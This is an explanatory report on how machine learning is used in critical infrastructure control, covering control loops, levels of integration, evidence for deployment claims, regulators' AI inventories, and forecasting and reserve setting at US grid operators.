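# How far AI is used in the control of critical infrastructure today

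## How infrastructure is controlled and where a learned model can enter

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long: electricity grids, pipelines, water works, telecom networks, payments, railways, roads and air traffic control. Automatic control has run much of it for decades. Machine learning, in which software's behaviour comes from fitting it to data instead of from hand-written rules or equations, arrived later and has spread unevenly. A model that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand and a model that opens a valve both count as "AI in critical infrastructure", but only the second operates equipment directly. To tell such cases apart, readers need to know how the control works without a learned model.

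Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. NIST, the US standards institute, reports in its 2023 guide to OT security that all sixteen sectors the US government classes as critical contain OT. The guide describes three ways to run an OT system. In manual mode, people control everything. In an open loop, established settings determine the output, as with a street lamp on a timer. In a closed loop, the output feeds back into the input, so the system corrects itself.

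### A control loop in numbers

In a closed loop, a sensor measures a physical quantity. A controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, the target value, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, motor or breaker, carries out the correction, and the cycle repeats.

Take a drinking-water tank with a floor area of 50 square metres and a setpoint of 4.00 metres. The town draws 2.0 cubic metres a minute and the pump supplies the same, so the level holds. Just after the reading at minute 0, the town's draw rises to 3.0. Once a minute the controller works out a new pump flow:

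pump flow = 2.0 + 10 × error + 0.5 × accumulated error

The error is the setpoint minus the measured level, in metres, and the accumulated error is the running sum of those errors.

| Minute | Level (m) | Error (m) | Proportional term | Integral term | Pump flow (m³/min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.980 | 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 2.21 |
| 2 | 3.964 | 0.036 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 2.39 |
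| 5 | 3.936 | 0.064 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 2.76 |
| 9 | 3.925 | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 3.01 |
| 60 | 3.997 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 3.01 |

In the first minute the tank loses one cubic metre more than it gains, and because its area is 50 square metres, the level drops two centimetres. The pump speeds up, but it supplies less than the town uses until minute 9, when the level is 7.5 centimetres low. After an hour the gap has shrunk to three millimetres. With the proportional term alone, the tank would have settled 10 centimetres low, because that term needs an error of that size to supply the extra 1.0 cubic metre a minute. The integral term grows for as long as any error remains, and eventually supplies all of the extra flow. This is a proportional-integral controller, which is widely used in classical automatic control.

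The controller stores the accumulated error, but it does not learn. The constants 10 and 0.5 stay as an engineer set them, and anyone with the formula and the readings can recompute every pump command by hand.

A learned model could enter this loop at several points. It could estimate the level from other readings when the level sensor fails. It could forecast the town's draw, so that the pump speeds up before the level drops. It could adjust the setpoint, for example to fill the tank higher overnight when electricity is cheap, while the formula still holds the tank at that level. It could replace the formula and command the pump directly. Or it could remain outside the loop and raise an alarm when the pump vibrates abnormally. These roles give the model very different amounts of control over the tank, but a press release could describe any of them as AI-controlled water supply.

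### Layers, and the time each one allows

A real system contains many such loops, arranged in layers. NIST describes nested loops in which the result of one sets the target for another, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. The bottom layer consists of field devices, including protective relays, which trip a breaker when they detect a fault on a line. Most such devices have local programming and act without instructions from the control centre. Above them, small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) and remote terminal units (RTUs) control the local process.

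A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers measurements from equipment that may be hundreds of kilometres apart, displays them in a control centre, and sends commands back to the equipment. Depending on the set-up, a program or an operator issues those commands. Operators also change setpoints on screen. Planners schedule maintenance and decide which plant should be available the following week.

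| Layer | What is there | Typical time to act | What a learned model could do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Sensors, valves, breakers, protective relays | Milliseconds | Little; the sensors supply training data |
| Local control | PLCs, RTUs | Milliseconds to seconds | Detect local faults, balance load |
| SCADA | Control server, communications, displays | Seconds to minutes | Warn of failing equipment |
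| Control room | Operators, scheduling programs | Minutes to hours | Forecast, recommend actions |
| Planning office | Analysts, maintenance planners | Hours to weeks | Predict repairs, search documents |

The last column largely follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued jointly with eight other agencies from seven countries. It places predictive models mainly in the operational layers and language models mainly in the business networks above them, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. It also notes that some modern PLCs already run small pre-trained models. Because the guidance covers both "established and potential" uses, a use listed there may not be deployed yet. The agencies also warn that some OT devices now come with AI built in, so an operator may own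 a learned model without having meant to buy one. They advise operators to ask vendors to disclose such features and provide a way to switch them off.

The time available limits what people can do at each layer. NIST observes that humans may be unable to match the speed and regularity some processes require, which is why automatic controllers exist. Nobody can approve a relay's signal to trip a breaker within a few hundredths of a second, so a learned model at that layer would have to act without human approval. When a model helps plan next week's maintenance, people have days to object. CISA cautions that AI systems may also miss the strict timing requirements of OT, a drawback that matters most where the model takes part in control.

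### What is fitted to data

These layers contain four kinds of software, most easily distinguished by which of their parts are fitted to data.

Classical automatic control uses little or nothing learned from data. An engineer may tune the tank's two constants by watching how the level responds, but the engineer wrote the formula and knows what each constant does. Likewise, people set the thresholds that protective relays use.

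Mathematical optimisation looks more sophisticated but is just as explicit. Suppose power station A offers up to 600 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour and station B offers up to 500 at $50. A dispatch program, the software that sets how much each power station produces, must minimise 20a + 50b, where a and b are the two outputs, subject to a + b = demand, a ≤ 600 and b ≤ 500. With demand at 900 megawatts, the solution is 600 from A and 300 from B. The program may handle thousands of such variables, and its answer may surprise its operators, but every price and limit in it is a stated input, and it does not learn from past data.

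Machine learning starts from a flexible formula whose constants mean nothing by themselves, and a training procedure adjusts them until the outputs match recorded examples. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the country's main electricity market, used a very small neural network to forecast demand five minutes ahead. *Evaluation of Neural Network Models for Australian Energy Market Operators Five Minute* (Hagenbuchner and Tsoi, 2016) describes a network with nine inputs, four intermediate units and one output, which makes forty adjustable weights, not counting any constant offsets. The inputs were logarithms of the ratios between successive demand readings, from two short windows a week apart. The output was the logarithm of the ratio between demand five minutes ahead and current demand. If the network produced 0.01 when demand was 8,000 megawatts, the forecast was 8,000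 × e^0.01, or about 8,080 megawatts.

Language models are machine-learning models on a far larger scale, with billions of weights fitted mostly to text. They take instructions in ordinary language and respond with text or commands. Developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. This is a drawback in a control system, and CISA and its partners conclude that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

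Organisations do not always use the terms "AI" and "machine learning" in line with these boundaries, so the word "AI" in an announcement does not show whether a system contains a learned model. CISA counts ladder logic, the decades-old programming style of PLCs, among AI systems that use no machine learning, and treats traditional statistical modelling as separate from machine learning. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the grid operator for most of Texas, lists linear regression, the fitting of a straight line, as a machine-learning technique. If a learned model is one fitted to data, linear regression is a very simple learned model and ladder logic is not one.

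A learned model usually stops learning once it is in service. Training fixes its weights, and from then on it applies the same arithmetic to each new input, much as the tank controller does. David Edelman built AEMO's network in 1997 for the grid company TransGrid and trained it on demand from the 1990s. By 2016 rooftop solar and a new electricity market had changed the pattern of demand, but the weights still reflected the old one. Hagenbuchner and Tsoi also point out that seven of the nine inputs at 16:05 carried the same information as at 16:00, so a network that had erred at 16:00 was prone to make much the same error five minutes later, with no means of learning from the first.

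The remedy is to train a new version and swap it in, like any other software release. But when AEMO retrained on newer data, the new network forecast worse than the old one in most cases, which Hagenbuchner and Tsoi attribute to limitations of the training software and errors in using it. In the meantime, AEMO adjusted the forecasts to compensate for known faults. ERCOT expects to tune its models continually because the Texas grid keeps changing. One advantage of freezing a model is that engineers have tested the exact version in use.

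### Five levels of integration

A model's possible effect on the physical world depends more on how its output is used than on the type of model. These uses fall into five levels.

In offline analysis, the model works on stored data, and live operation does not wait for the result. In August 2025, ERCOT was developing such a tool to find electricity prices distorted by faulty input data. The existing rule-based check was slow, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months.

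An advisory model gives its output to a person, and nothing changes unless that person acts. ERCOT staff have forecasts of how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, in five-minute steps for the next two hours and in longer steps for the next week. The main forecast averages the results of seven learned models. It appears on an internal web page, and staff decide how to respond.

Automatic input means that the model's outputs go into a conventional program without individual approval, and that program then decides and acts. Demand forecasts for electricity dispatch are the standard example.

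In a bounded closed loop, the model's output changes the system without approval, but within fixed limits and with a conventional fallback. For example, a learned model might reset the tank's target level every 15 minutes to a value between 3.5 and 4.5 metres. The old formula still runs the pump, a float switch cuts the power at 4.8 metres, and the target returns to 4.0 metres if the model stops responding.

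In a full closed loop, the model commands the pump directly, without the range, the float switch or the fallback. The limit's independence matters because a maximum level written into the same software as the model may fail along with it, whereas a float switch doesn't depend on that software. CISA and its partners recommend mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual operation, so an operator who followed their guidance would have no full closed loops.

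Of the five, people most often misclassify automatic input. In Western Australia's electricity market, according to the *Operational Forecasting Review* from DEED, the state's energy department, AEMO first forecasts demand and wind and solar output. The dispatch process then uses those forecasts together with the offers from market participants. In the example of the two power stations, suppose the forecast is 950 megawatts when true demand will be 900. The program then orders 350 megawatts from station B instead of 300. The model behind the forecast isn't advisory, because nobody approved the forecast. But the order to station B came from an optimisation program with its own limits, not from the model, and faster classical controls will trim the surplus as the grid's frequency begins to rise.

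Those limits do not catch a demand forecast that is wrong by a believable amount. The program checks that station B can produce 350 megawatts and that the lines can carry it, but it cannot check whether demand will be 950 megawatts. Somebody would notice a forecast of 5,000, because the program would find no solution.

People could not approve each forecast individually in any case. AEMO produces about 3 million point forecasts a day (Akman, 2025, *Recent Developments in Incorporating Weather for Operational Forecasting at AEMO*), or about 35 a second, including those that don't come from learned models. The forecasts feed dispatch five minutes ahead, schedules for the next hour and the next day, and a weekly check that enough plant will be available. People supervise the forecasts as a whole, with analysts reviewing the day's forecasts against the weather and adjusting them where needed,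 while control room staff monitor demand. Their ability to step in is a real safeguard, but most forecasts go through as the model produced them.

### When approval becomes a formality

The five levels describe formal authority, meaning whether the rules require a person to act. Practical authority can differ. An operator who has accepted the last four hundred recommendations and found them all sensible may well accept the next one without reading it. The system is then still formally advisory, but it operates almost as a closed loop, with a delay while the operator approves each action.

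A high acceptance rate proves little by itself, because a good model and an inattentive operator both produce one. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and operators accept 995. Even if all five refusals were of wrong recommendations, operators still accepted 15 wrong ones. It would be more useful to know how often operators refuse wrong recommendations, but that is harder to measure, since someone must establish afterwards which ones were wrong or plant a few bad ones on purpose.

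Whether an operator can really refuse also depends on circumstances that the formal level leaves out. Thirty seconds may be too short to check a switching plan. An operator who sees the plant only through the model's own display can't check the model independently, so CISA suggests training staff to confirm AI outputs by other means, such as a separate temperature or vibration sensor, a voltage reading, or what they can see and hear themselves. CISA also warns that relying heavily on AI can erode the manual skills people need when it fails. Operators who have lost those skills are also less able to overrule the model.

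Default settings also matter, because some systems carry out a recommendation unless the operator objects within, say, a minute. In these systems the model is in a closed loop and the operator holds a veto, although the arrangement may look like an approval step. Conversely, a pump under a bounded closed loop, with an experienced operator watching the level and a switch within reach, may be under closer human control than an "advisory" system whose operator clicks through a queue. It still makes sense to start with the formal level, because one can usually establish it from documents. Establishing practical authority takes observation, and few operators publish any.

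Failures can spread through infrastructure without any help from AI. NIST gives the example of a grid operator that loses the microwave links behind its SCADA system. A large generator goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance cascades into a wide blackout that shuts down refineries, water treatment and pipelines that depend on the grid. What a learned model adds to such a cascade depends on the level of control at which it operates. A bad recommendation does harm only if a person at each site accepts it, provided that person is really deciding. A bad forecast used as automatic input affects every power station that follows the program's instructions within one dispatch cycle. Bounded loops limit the damage at each site but not the total. If 500 pumping stations run copies of the same model, and each may vary its load by 0.2 megawatts, a shared error can shift 100 megawatts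 at once with every station inside its limits. CISA and its partners list a higher risk of cascading failure from "tighter coupling of actions" among the possible effects of unreliable AI in OT, and caution that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Anyone arguing that AI will make failures spread faster therefore needs to show that models operate at levels where their errors spread without delay, and that many of these systems rely on the same model or the same data.

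## How to tell a working deployment from a claimed one

Even the authorities that supervise utilities may not know which learned models those companies run. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reported that New York's Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, opened an inquiry on 17 September 2026 into how gas, water and electric companies use AI. The regulators noted that the actual extent of AI in the utilities' operations "remains unclear", according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*. Until inventories are available, most of the public evidence consists of press releases, news reports and a few surveys, and little of it is detailed enough to place a system on the five-level scale.

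### New York's inventory

Under the commission's order, each utility must file "a complete inventory" of its AI uses and disclose its policies and procedures for them. The commission will then compare those procedures with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year, explain how they use AI, and state whether each model is classical machine learning or generative AI. The first filings were due in 60 days, or about 16 November. National Grid, one of the state's major utilities, promised to provide its inventory. As of early December, no utility's inventory appears to have received press coverage.

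The commission's definition covers more than learned models. The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, given objectives set by people, can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The water-tank controller described earlier qualifies, since engineers give it a target level and it decides how fast the pump runs. So does a dispatch program that learns nothing. The commission probably has learned models in mind, because neither of its two model types describes a fixed formula, but a cautious compliance department might list its controllers anyway. A water utility might have 40 conventional pump controllers, three demand forecasts based on linear regression, and one neural network that spots failing pumps. It could justify reporting 44 AI systems, four, or one.

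The publicly described uses are modest. New York utilities use AI to model outages and electricity consumption. National Grid has a system, GridCARE, that helps free up grid capacity for large new customers, and the New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone data for managing vegetation. Con Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI to improve customer service, find potential equipment problems early, and strengthen inspection and mapping. None of these descriptions mentions a model operating equipment, but they also omit who acts on the output, so readers can only guess that most of the uses are offline or advisory.

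Small changes in wording can make a use of AI sound more powerful as news outlets repeat a story. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) listed "outage modeling" among the uses. A day later, The News International reported that utilities were using AI to "manage outages". Modelling an outage means estimating where and when the power may fail, while managing one could include switching lines. A tool for "outage management" may also just process outage reports, like the one California's grid operator, California ISO, announced in 2025.

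Accounts of an earlier inquiry in Arizona also differ. In *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026), a press release from the state regulator, the Arizona Corporation Commission, the commissioner "requests" information from electric, gas and larger water companies about their use of AI in operations, including forecasting, storm response and buying equipment. EEPower's *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026), an opinion article in an engineering trade publication, describes the commissioner as "directing" companies to provide it. The difference affects the evidence because a company with little to show may ignore a request. According to Priest, in *Power play*, the commissioner's letter also covered AI that companies are "planning to use", so anyone who tallies the replies will need to separate plans from working systems.

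The word "audit" in coverage of New York's order can also mislead. The companies are compiling the lists themselves, and the review the commission has described covers their procedures, not the models' accuracy. The lists can show that a company says it uses a model for a stated purpose, but finding out whether the model works would require testing it.

### What adoption surveys can support

Researchers can survey companies directly, but an average score can hide how many systems are working. In a hypothetical survey, 50 grid companies score each use of AI from 0 (will not use) to 5 (in production). The mean score is 2.8 for load forecasting and 1.0 for generating switching orders, the step-by-step instructions for disconnecting and reconnecting grid equipment.

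The ranking shows that these companies are further along with forecasts than with instructions for operating equipment, but the averages are not enough to tell how many have a working system. The mean of 2.8 for load forecasting is compatible with any number of working systems from none to 28. The scores add up to 140, which the companies could reach with none in production, if 40 answered 3 and ten answered 2, or with 28 in production and the other 22 at 0. For switching orders, the same arithmetic allows at most ten working systems.

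If companies with AI projects are more likely to respond, the averages also overstate adoption. Respondents may also be wrong about which of their tools use AI, particularly where marketing exaggerates it. A larger sample would not fix this, because it would only estimate more precisely what respondents believe. The same problem arises when telecom operators rate their own networks on a scale of autonomy levels.

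Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, according to a Deloitte figure that The News International reported in September 2026. The figure covers business in general, and pilots in control rooms may do better or worse. It is still a good reason not to count a pilot as a deployment, particularly when the only evidence is an announcement that the pilot would begin.

A survey could establish how far AI is used in control by asking companies how many AI systems they have in production, by function and level of integration, and checking a sample of the answers against the products' technical documents. The common question "does your company use AI?" is much less useful, since a company that uses AI only to answer customers' emails would truthfully say yes.

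### Four grades of evidence

It helps to rate each claim by how well somebody has documented it, separately from how much authority the model has.

| Grade | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A vendor's statement only | Emerald AI's description of its data-centre software |
| 2 | The operator confirms use | Con Edison's email about AI in inspections |
| 3 | An operator or regulator document that states function, authority and dates | Invented: a regulator's filing stating that a model has set pump speeds since May 2025, within fixed limits |
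| 4 | Independent measurement, audit or incident record | Hagenbuchner and Tsoi's tests of AEMO's neural network |

A claim with a low grade can still be true. Emerald AI sells software that helps data centres cut their power use when a utility asks. Its head of product, Mansi Shah, told Utility Dive that the software "does not directly control utility or data center operations" and that utilities keep full authority over dispatch. The statement is clear about authority and more modest than much marketing, but it is still the vendor's own account.

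Confirmation from an operator is better, because the operator knows what it has switched on and usually has nothing to sell. Exelon, one of the largest US utility companies, is an exception. Its investment arm bought a minority stake in Continuum Industries in September 2026, and Exelon's companies will use Continuum's planning software. If Exelon later praises the software, it will do so as a part-owner as well as a customer.

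Operators also announce things they have not yet done. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, described its work with Google at a press conference in September 2026. It was already using one of Google's AI platforms to speed up financial forecasting. Google was also helping to build a custom model to forecast electricity demand, and the utility's chief financial officer, Tami Wilson, said that Google's weather model "could" dramatically improve the forecasts. The utility planned to have AI agents carry out multi-step processes autonomously, but declined to disclose which ones. The announcement is therefore grade 2 evidence of AI in financial planning, but only evidence of a project in demand forecasting and of an intention to use agents. The utility was also rolling out several hundred software licences, but the number of licences is a poor guide to how much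 its control room relies on AI.

An operator's document does not automatically reach grade 3 and needs to be read sentence by sentence. In its 2025 white paper, ERCOT lists uses of machine learning in grid operations and planning, and writes that decision-support systems based on it "can assist" operators in real time. This wording describes what such systems are able to do and does not establish that any have been deployed.

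Evidence at grade 4 is scarce, partly because it depends on records that many companies may not keep. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, quotes an expert who believes most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. If so, investigators might have no way to establish a learned model's part in an accident. EEPower's article recommends a tamper-proof log of every step, and a record of each retraining like the one engineers keep when they change a protective relay's settings.

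Each grade applies to a single claim, so one system can have several grades. An operator's manual may establish that a model sets pump speeds, while the supplier's brochure is the only source for the energy it saves. Even strong evidence gets old. The 2016 tests of AEMO's network show how it performed at the time, but they cannot show what AEMO runs today.

### Six questions for a vendor's claim

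The claim "Our AI controls 500 pumping stations and cuts their energy use by 20%" is invented, but it is of a familiar type. The table lists six questions it leaves open, with answers that are also invented.

| Question | Answer after checking |
|---|---|
| What is learned? | A model that suggests a daily pumping schedule; the alarms and displays use fixed rules |
| What acts on the output? | An operator, who may enter the schedule by hand |
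| Since when? | March 2026, although the 500 stations include customers since 2019 |
| On what share of sites or decisions? | 12 of the 500 stations |
| Against which baseline? | The same 12 stations before they got new pumps |
| What happens when it is off? | Operators go back to the old schedule |

The vendor has sold software to all 500 stations, but at 320 of them it only displays readings, raises alarms and passes on the operators' start and stop commands. The other 180 also send data to the vendor. Of those, 40 have paid for the scheduling model, and operators consult it at 12. The vendor could defend the word "controls" because operators at all 500 stations start and stop their pumps through its screens. In this report's terms, though, the claim amounts to an advisory model in use at 12 stations.

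The model's part would be even smaller if we counted decisions. It suggests one schedule a day, while a conventional controller that adjusts the pump once a minute issues 1,440 commands a day. But one schedule can matter more than many small corrections, so the number of decisions is useful only alongside what each one can change. Units also matter in real claims. According to Utility Dive, Continuum says its software has examined over 420,000 miles of options for new infrastructure. Those are possible routes, and a planner may compare many of them before choosing one.

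The energy saving also depends on the baseline. Suppose each of the 12 stations used 100 megawatt-hours a month with its old pumps, 84 with new ones, and 80 once operators also had the model's advice. The total saving is 20%, but the new pumps account for 16 of the 20 megawatt-hours saved at each station. The model's advice saved the other 4, just under 5% of what the station used with new pumps alone. If the other 488 stations also use 84 megawatt-hours each, the model has cut the energy use of all 500 by about 0.1%.

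Asking what happens when the model is off shows how far the operator depends on it. In this case, the electricity bill would rise slightly. Losing the model would be more worrying if nobody had used the old schedule for years, or if the staff who understood it had left.

These details also change the risk. In the earlier example, an error shared by all 500 stations could shift 100 megawatts at once. If the system only advises operators at 12 such stations, the error could shift at most 2.4 megawatts, and only if all 12 operators accepted the bad schedule. An analyst who took the vendor's sentence literally would overestimate the possible shift about fortyfold.

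### Models that nobody counts

Companies can also have more learned models than their records show. EEPower's article claims that most utilities run more AI than their leaders realise, inside vendor platforms, analytics tools and control systems, and that often nobody in particular is responsible for it. This is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the article offers no data for "most" and its images come from a supplier to the industry. It is still credible that AI enters utilities unnoticed through their suppliers. CISA and its partners have warned operators about equipment that arrives with AI built in, and the article notes that most utilities license their models instead of building them.

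An inventory can miss a learned model for several reasons. Purchasing records may list a product by name without mentioning what is inside it. A supplier may add a learned feature in a routine software update, long after the buyer approved the product. One customer may run a product with its learned component and another without it, so the brochure can't show whether a particular customer uses it. AEMO's neural network dates from 1997, and people who have used a forecasting tool for twenty years may not think of it as AI. Staff confusion about which tools contain AI can therefore cause an undercount as easily as an overcount.

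A company can find AI more reliably by checking its full list of software and devices than by asking each department whether it uses AI, which will miss many of these cases. For every product, the company asks the supplier whether any part is fitted to data, what that part can change, and how to switch it off. This is slow, and suppliers may treat some answers as trade secrets. EEPower's article proposes a reasonable limit, under which regulators learn what a system does, what authority it has and how it has performed, but not how the supplier built it.

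A state's inventory could reach the correct total of 300 AI systems while including 100 that contain no learned model and missing 100 that do. The missing systems may matter more for failures that spread, because a supplier can sell the same model to many companies. If 30 utilities bought the same controller containing the same model, their inventories would show the connection only if each recorded the supplier and version. Press accounts of New York's order mention the use and type of model, but not whether utilities must name the supplier.

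## Forecasts and bids in electricity dispatch

Grid operators publish more about their software than most utilities do, partly because the companies that trade in their markets need to know how dispatch works. PJM serves about 65 million people in Washington, D.C., and 13 mostly eastern states. MISO, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, serves 45 million in 15 central states and the Canadian province of Manitoba. ERCOT runs most of the Texas grid. All three use machine-learning models to forecast, while conventional programs calculate the instructions sent to power stations.

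### One operating day

PJM prepares for each day by forecasting demand, or load, for every hour of the coming week. The day-ahead market closes at 11:00 the day before, according to *Hourly Electricity Load Forecasting Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (Wu, Walter and Giacomoni, 2024). By then, power stations have offered their output at stated prices, and buyers have bid for the electricity they expect to need. An optimisation program then picks the cheapest offers that satisfy the bids and that the lines can carry.

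Buyers may bid for too little electricity, so at 18:00 PJM runs a second program, which checks the schedule against PJM's own forecast and commits more stations if necessary. Committing a station means ordering it to be ready to run. Large steam plants can take many hours to start, so PJM has to decide before the demand appears.

On the day itself, another forecast covers the next six hours in five-minute steps and feeds into the dispatch program, according to PJM's *Load Forecasting*. The program's calculation is similar to the earlier one with stations A and B, but it covers more than 1,400 generation sources and must also stay within the grid's physical limits.

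Between dispatch instructions, automatic generation control corrects the remaining mismatch of supply and demand. Every few seconds it measures how far the grid's frequency has drifted from 60 hertz and how far the flows to neighbouring grids differ from the schedule. It combines the two into one error and adjusts the output of participating plants to reduce that error. This is feedback control, like the water-tank controller, and no part of it is learned from data.

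Operators also pay for reserves, spare capacity that can respond at different speeds. Howard's *Operations Risk Assessment and Uncertainty Management* lists three of MISO's reserve products: regulation covers four seconds to five minutes, ramp capability 10 to 30 minutes, and short-term reserve 30 minutes to three hours. A new market design in Texas, in use since December 2025, also relies on conventional optimisation. It optimises energy and reserves together and includes batteries (ERCOT, 2026).

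| Step | When | Method | Learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | A week ahead down to five minutes | Neural networks, regression, pattern matching, staff adjustments | Largely |
| Wind and solar forecast | A week ahead down to five minutes | Weather-based models, often from suppliers | Often in part |
| Reserve requirement | Mostly the day before | Operating rules; at MISO, also a risk model | Partly, at MISO |
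| Commitment of stations | Day before and during the day | Optimisation | No |
| Dispatch | Every five minutes | Optimisation | No |
| Automatic generation control | Every few seconds | Feedback | No |

### How the forecasts have changed

In *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*, a presentation from New England's grid operator, Zheng calls demand forecasting the most successful application of AI in grid operations. Demand forecasting suits machine learning because operators have years of records and learn within hours how wrong each forecast was.

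PJM's *Operations Forecast Education* (2023) describes eight models for forecasting demand, some neural networks and the rest pattern-matching programs. One network relies mainly on temperature, another on an index of how hot it feels, and others suit sudden changes in the weather, according to PJM's *Load Forecasting Education* (2020). The pattern-matching programs search for past days that resemble the coming one. They have no weights to train, although ERCOT counts a close relative, the k-nearest-neighbours method, as machine learning. PJM's operators then use their own judgement to adjust the forecasts for the current and next day.

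Wu and colleagues tested a possible replacement for the production forecast on data from April 2023 to May 2024. Their method, XGBoost, builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. In one comparison, it reduced the typical error for the whole of PJM by 20%, from 1,909 megawatts to 1,523. In another, it reduced the error by 31%, from 1,835 megawatts to 1,267. These tests used past data and do not establish that PJM put the model into service.

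The new model improved the forecast in every large zone except Dominion, in Virginia, where data centres drew an average of 2.7 gigawatts in 2022 and 3.2 in 2023. Decision trees predict from past cases, so they tend to miss growth beyond the range of those cases. Wu and colleagues trained a second model to predict the first one's error and added the predicted error to the forecast. With that correction, the new method beat the production forecast in all four of their Dominion comparisons.

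To forecast demand, MISO feeds live and historical data into a neural network and a linear regression, and its staff can adjust the result by hand. It also buys day-ahead forecasts from two suppliers. *LAF-Net* (Jiang, Ghesmati and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned model that combines the two suppliers' forecasts. The model weights each supplier's forecast for every hour of the next day, based on when that supplier has erred in the past, and then adds a limited correction. In tests on past data, the model's average error for the whole system in March 2025 was 1,018 megawatts, 37% below the better supplier's 1,618. In July and August 2025, its average error was 1,101 megawatts, compared with 3,120 for the better supplier.

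MISO has gone further with wind and solar forecasts by automating the choice between suppliers. If one supplier's forecast is missing, unstable or poor, software switches to another and passes that forecast to dispatch. *Operationalizing Uncertainty* (Campbell, 2026) reports that this has avoided up to about 350 megawatts of wind error "in some cases". This best-case figure measures the benefit of switching suppliers, not of machine learning. Using local real-time weather data to improve wind and solar forecasts was still only a plan in June 2026. None of these figures isolates the contribution of AI weather models. In 2024, MISO planned to use several numerical weather models, which solve physical equations, for its demand scenarios, so even a learned demand forecast can depend on conventional weather forecasting.

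Besides the battery-charge forecasts described earlier, ERCOT has similar forecasts for large flexible loads, which are big customers, such as cryptocurrency mines, that can cut their use quickly. For some extreme weather, a separate deep-learning model provides an additional forecast. Both tools are advisory. Apart from these and the unfinished price-error tool, the uses that ERCOT listed for itself in 2025 were only possibilities. One is to speed up the calculation of power flows that respect the grid's limits, which now takes so long that ERCOT has to restrict its real-time studies. MISO's plans also include a partnership with Microsoft on market operations and planning. RTO Insider (2026) reported the announcement in January, but no deployment.

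### What happens to a 1.4-gigawatt error

If an operator forecasts demand of 70 gigawatts for 18:00 tomorrow and actual demand is 71.4, the forecast is too low by 1.4 gigawatts, or about 2%. A demand and an error of this size are realistic for MISO. Its demand averaged 73 gigawatts in autumn 2025, according to an operations report reproduced in Public Interest Organizations' *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing and Stay*, a filing with the US Department of Energy. In the March test, forecasts from the better of its two suppliers were off by 2.35% on average.

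Normally, updated forecasts remove much of the error before 18:00, because demand already runs high in the afternoon. MISO repeats its commitment process during the day and again within three hours of delivery, so it can still start gas turbines. If the updates catch 1.0 of the 1.4 gigawatts and the remaining 0.4 appears evenly over an hour, demand exceeds the forecast by another 33 megawatts every five minutes. Automatic generation control covers each small gap until the next dispatch instruction raises the output of running stations. The error costs money, because some of the extra power comes from expensive plants, but it does not endanger supply.

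In a worse case, the updates miss the entire 1.4-gigawatt shortfall, which develops within the hour at 117 megawatts every five minutes. The running stations can increase output fast enough, but they have only 0.9 gigawatts of spare capacity. Short-term reserve has to supply the other 0.5 gigawatts, and 1.5 gigawatts of it is available, so the grid can still meet demand.

If the cold that raised demand also shuts down 1.5 gigawatts of gas generation, the operator needs 2.9 gigawatts and has 2.4. It can import power, pay customers to use less, or draw on the reserves it keeps for the sudden loss of a large power station, though using those reserves leaves it exposed if such a loss follows. As a last resort, it disconnects customers. A forecast error of ordinary size is dangerous here because it coincides with another failure, and bad weather makes both more likely.

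Such days are hard to predict from average accuracy. PJM's hourly forecasts were off by an average of only 1.73% in January 2026, a month with a severe winter storm (Smith and Kimmel, 2026, *System Operations Report*).

### A learned model that helps set reserves

How much reserve to hold depends on how wrong the forecasts might be, which MISO now estimates with a learned model. *Short Term Reserve Product in MISO* (Tsai and Chen, 2022) describes the simpler method used before, which set a requirement that covered 97.14% of the risk in past data on normal days and added more on tight days to reach 99%. The reserve would fall short in roughly one case in 35 on a normal day and one in 100 on a tight day.

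The newer model predicts whether a day's risk will be low, medium or high. It accounts for forecast errors for demand, wind and solar, power-station failures, and trade with neighbouring grids. *Dynamic Reserve* (Ghesmati, Tsai and Wang, 2026) explains that MISO uses such predictions to set reserve requirements in its day-ahead and real-time markets. The optimisation program then buys the required amount.

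The model therefore influences which stations run, although staff can overrule it. *MISO Uncertainty Management* (Wang, 2024) reports that the model correctly predicted high risk before a storm in January 2024. Staff judged the resulting requirement too small for the expected cold and raised the extra reserve from 900 megawatts, enough for 99% of cases, to 1,600 megawatts, enough for 99.7%. The reserve needed rises steeply as rarer errors are covered. In December 2025 MISO still listed "automation" among its future plans for the system, so the model's role is somewhere between advisory and automatic input.

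The model's record in autumn 2025 was poor. The operations report in the filing by Public Interest Organizations gives an overall accuracy of 92% over 84 days, but the model missed all six high-risk days. A rule that never predicted high risk would have been right on 78 days, or 93%, so the model's overall accuracy was no better than that rule's, at least in a mild season. Missing a high-risk day matters more than a false alarm, because MISO may then buy too little reserve on a day when it needs more.

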